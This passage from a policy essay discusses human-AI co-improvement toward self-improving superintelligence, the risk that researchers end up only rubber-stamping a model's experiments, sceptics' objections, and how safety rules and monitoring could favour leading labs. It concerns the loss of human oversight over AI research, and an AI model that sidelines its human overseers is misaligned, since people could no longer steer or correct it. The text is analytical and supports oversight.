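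This calculation includes only time. When chips are scarce, even a quick experiment wastes needed computing capacity if it fails, so a person who prevents bad experiments is worth waiting for. A human partner could therefore remain useful for longer than the difference in speed suggests. But Weston and Foerster expect AI to surpass people in more and more respects, and they expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. Their argument that co-improvement is faster weakens as the method succeeds. After that, people would stay involved only if companies accepted the disadvantage or a law required it.

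The partnership between researchers and an AI model could become symbolic without anyone ending it. Researchers might still attend every planning session and have their names on every result, but only agree to experiments the model proposed. Laboratories could check for this by recording how often a person's contribution changed what the model did, and whether the change helped. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop" among its aims, though being part of the loop could mean choosing its direction or merely approving its output.

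### Objections from sceptics and smaller competitors

Some critics think these proposals are premature. One, in a forum essay on recursive self-improvement, calls the worry speculative and often overstated, and would rather see effort go into bias, misuse and wasted resources. Regulators do have limited staff, and a badly designed rule can stay in force after the fear that prompted it has passed. The objection is strongest against halting research now on the basis of forecasts, and weaker against thresholds, which impose little burden if no model reaches them, and against work on verification, which would take years and so could not be left until it was needed.

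Others fear that safety rules would protect the companies that already lead. A start-up could hardly afford the staff to read every transcript flagged by monitors like Anthropic's. A pause would also tend to leave the same companies in front when it ended.

Lehane, of OpenAI, would apply the strictest requirements only to the few rich laboratories with the most capable models, and leave start-ups and most open models alone. The company's policy blueprint, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, aims to reduce risk "without locking today’s industry structure into law". Lehane also fairly points out that the leading laboratories mostly set their own rules today, so rejecting public rules would leave them with that power.

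Exempting small companies leaves open who writes the rules for large ones. OpenAI wants a comprehensive federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, so a weak federal law could leave less supervision than before. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes a proposal for an American-led body that would give access to AI to countries and companies that joined and followed its rules. Access would be a strong incentive to comply, but everyone else would depend on standards that the leading companies had helped design, unless the body had enough experts of its own to overrule them.
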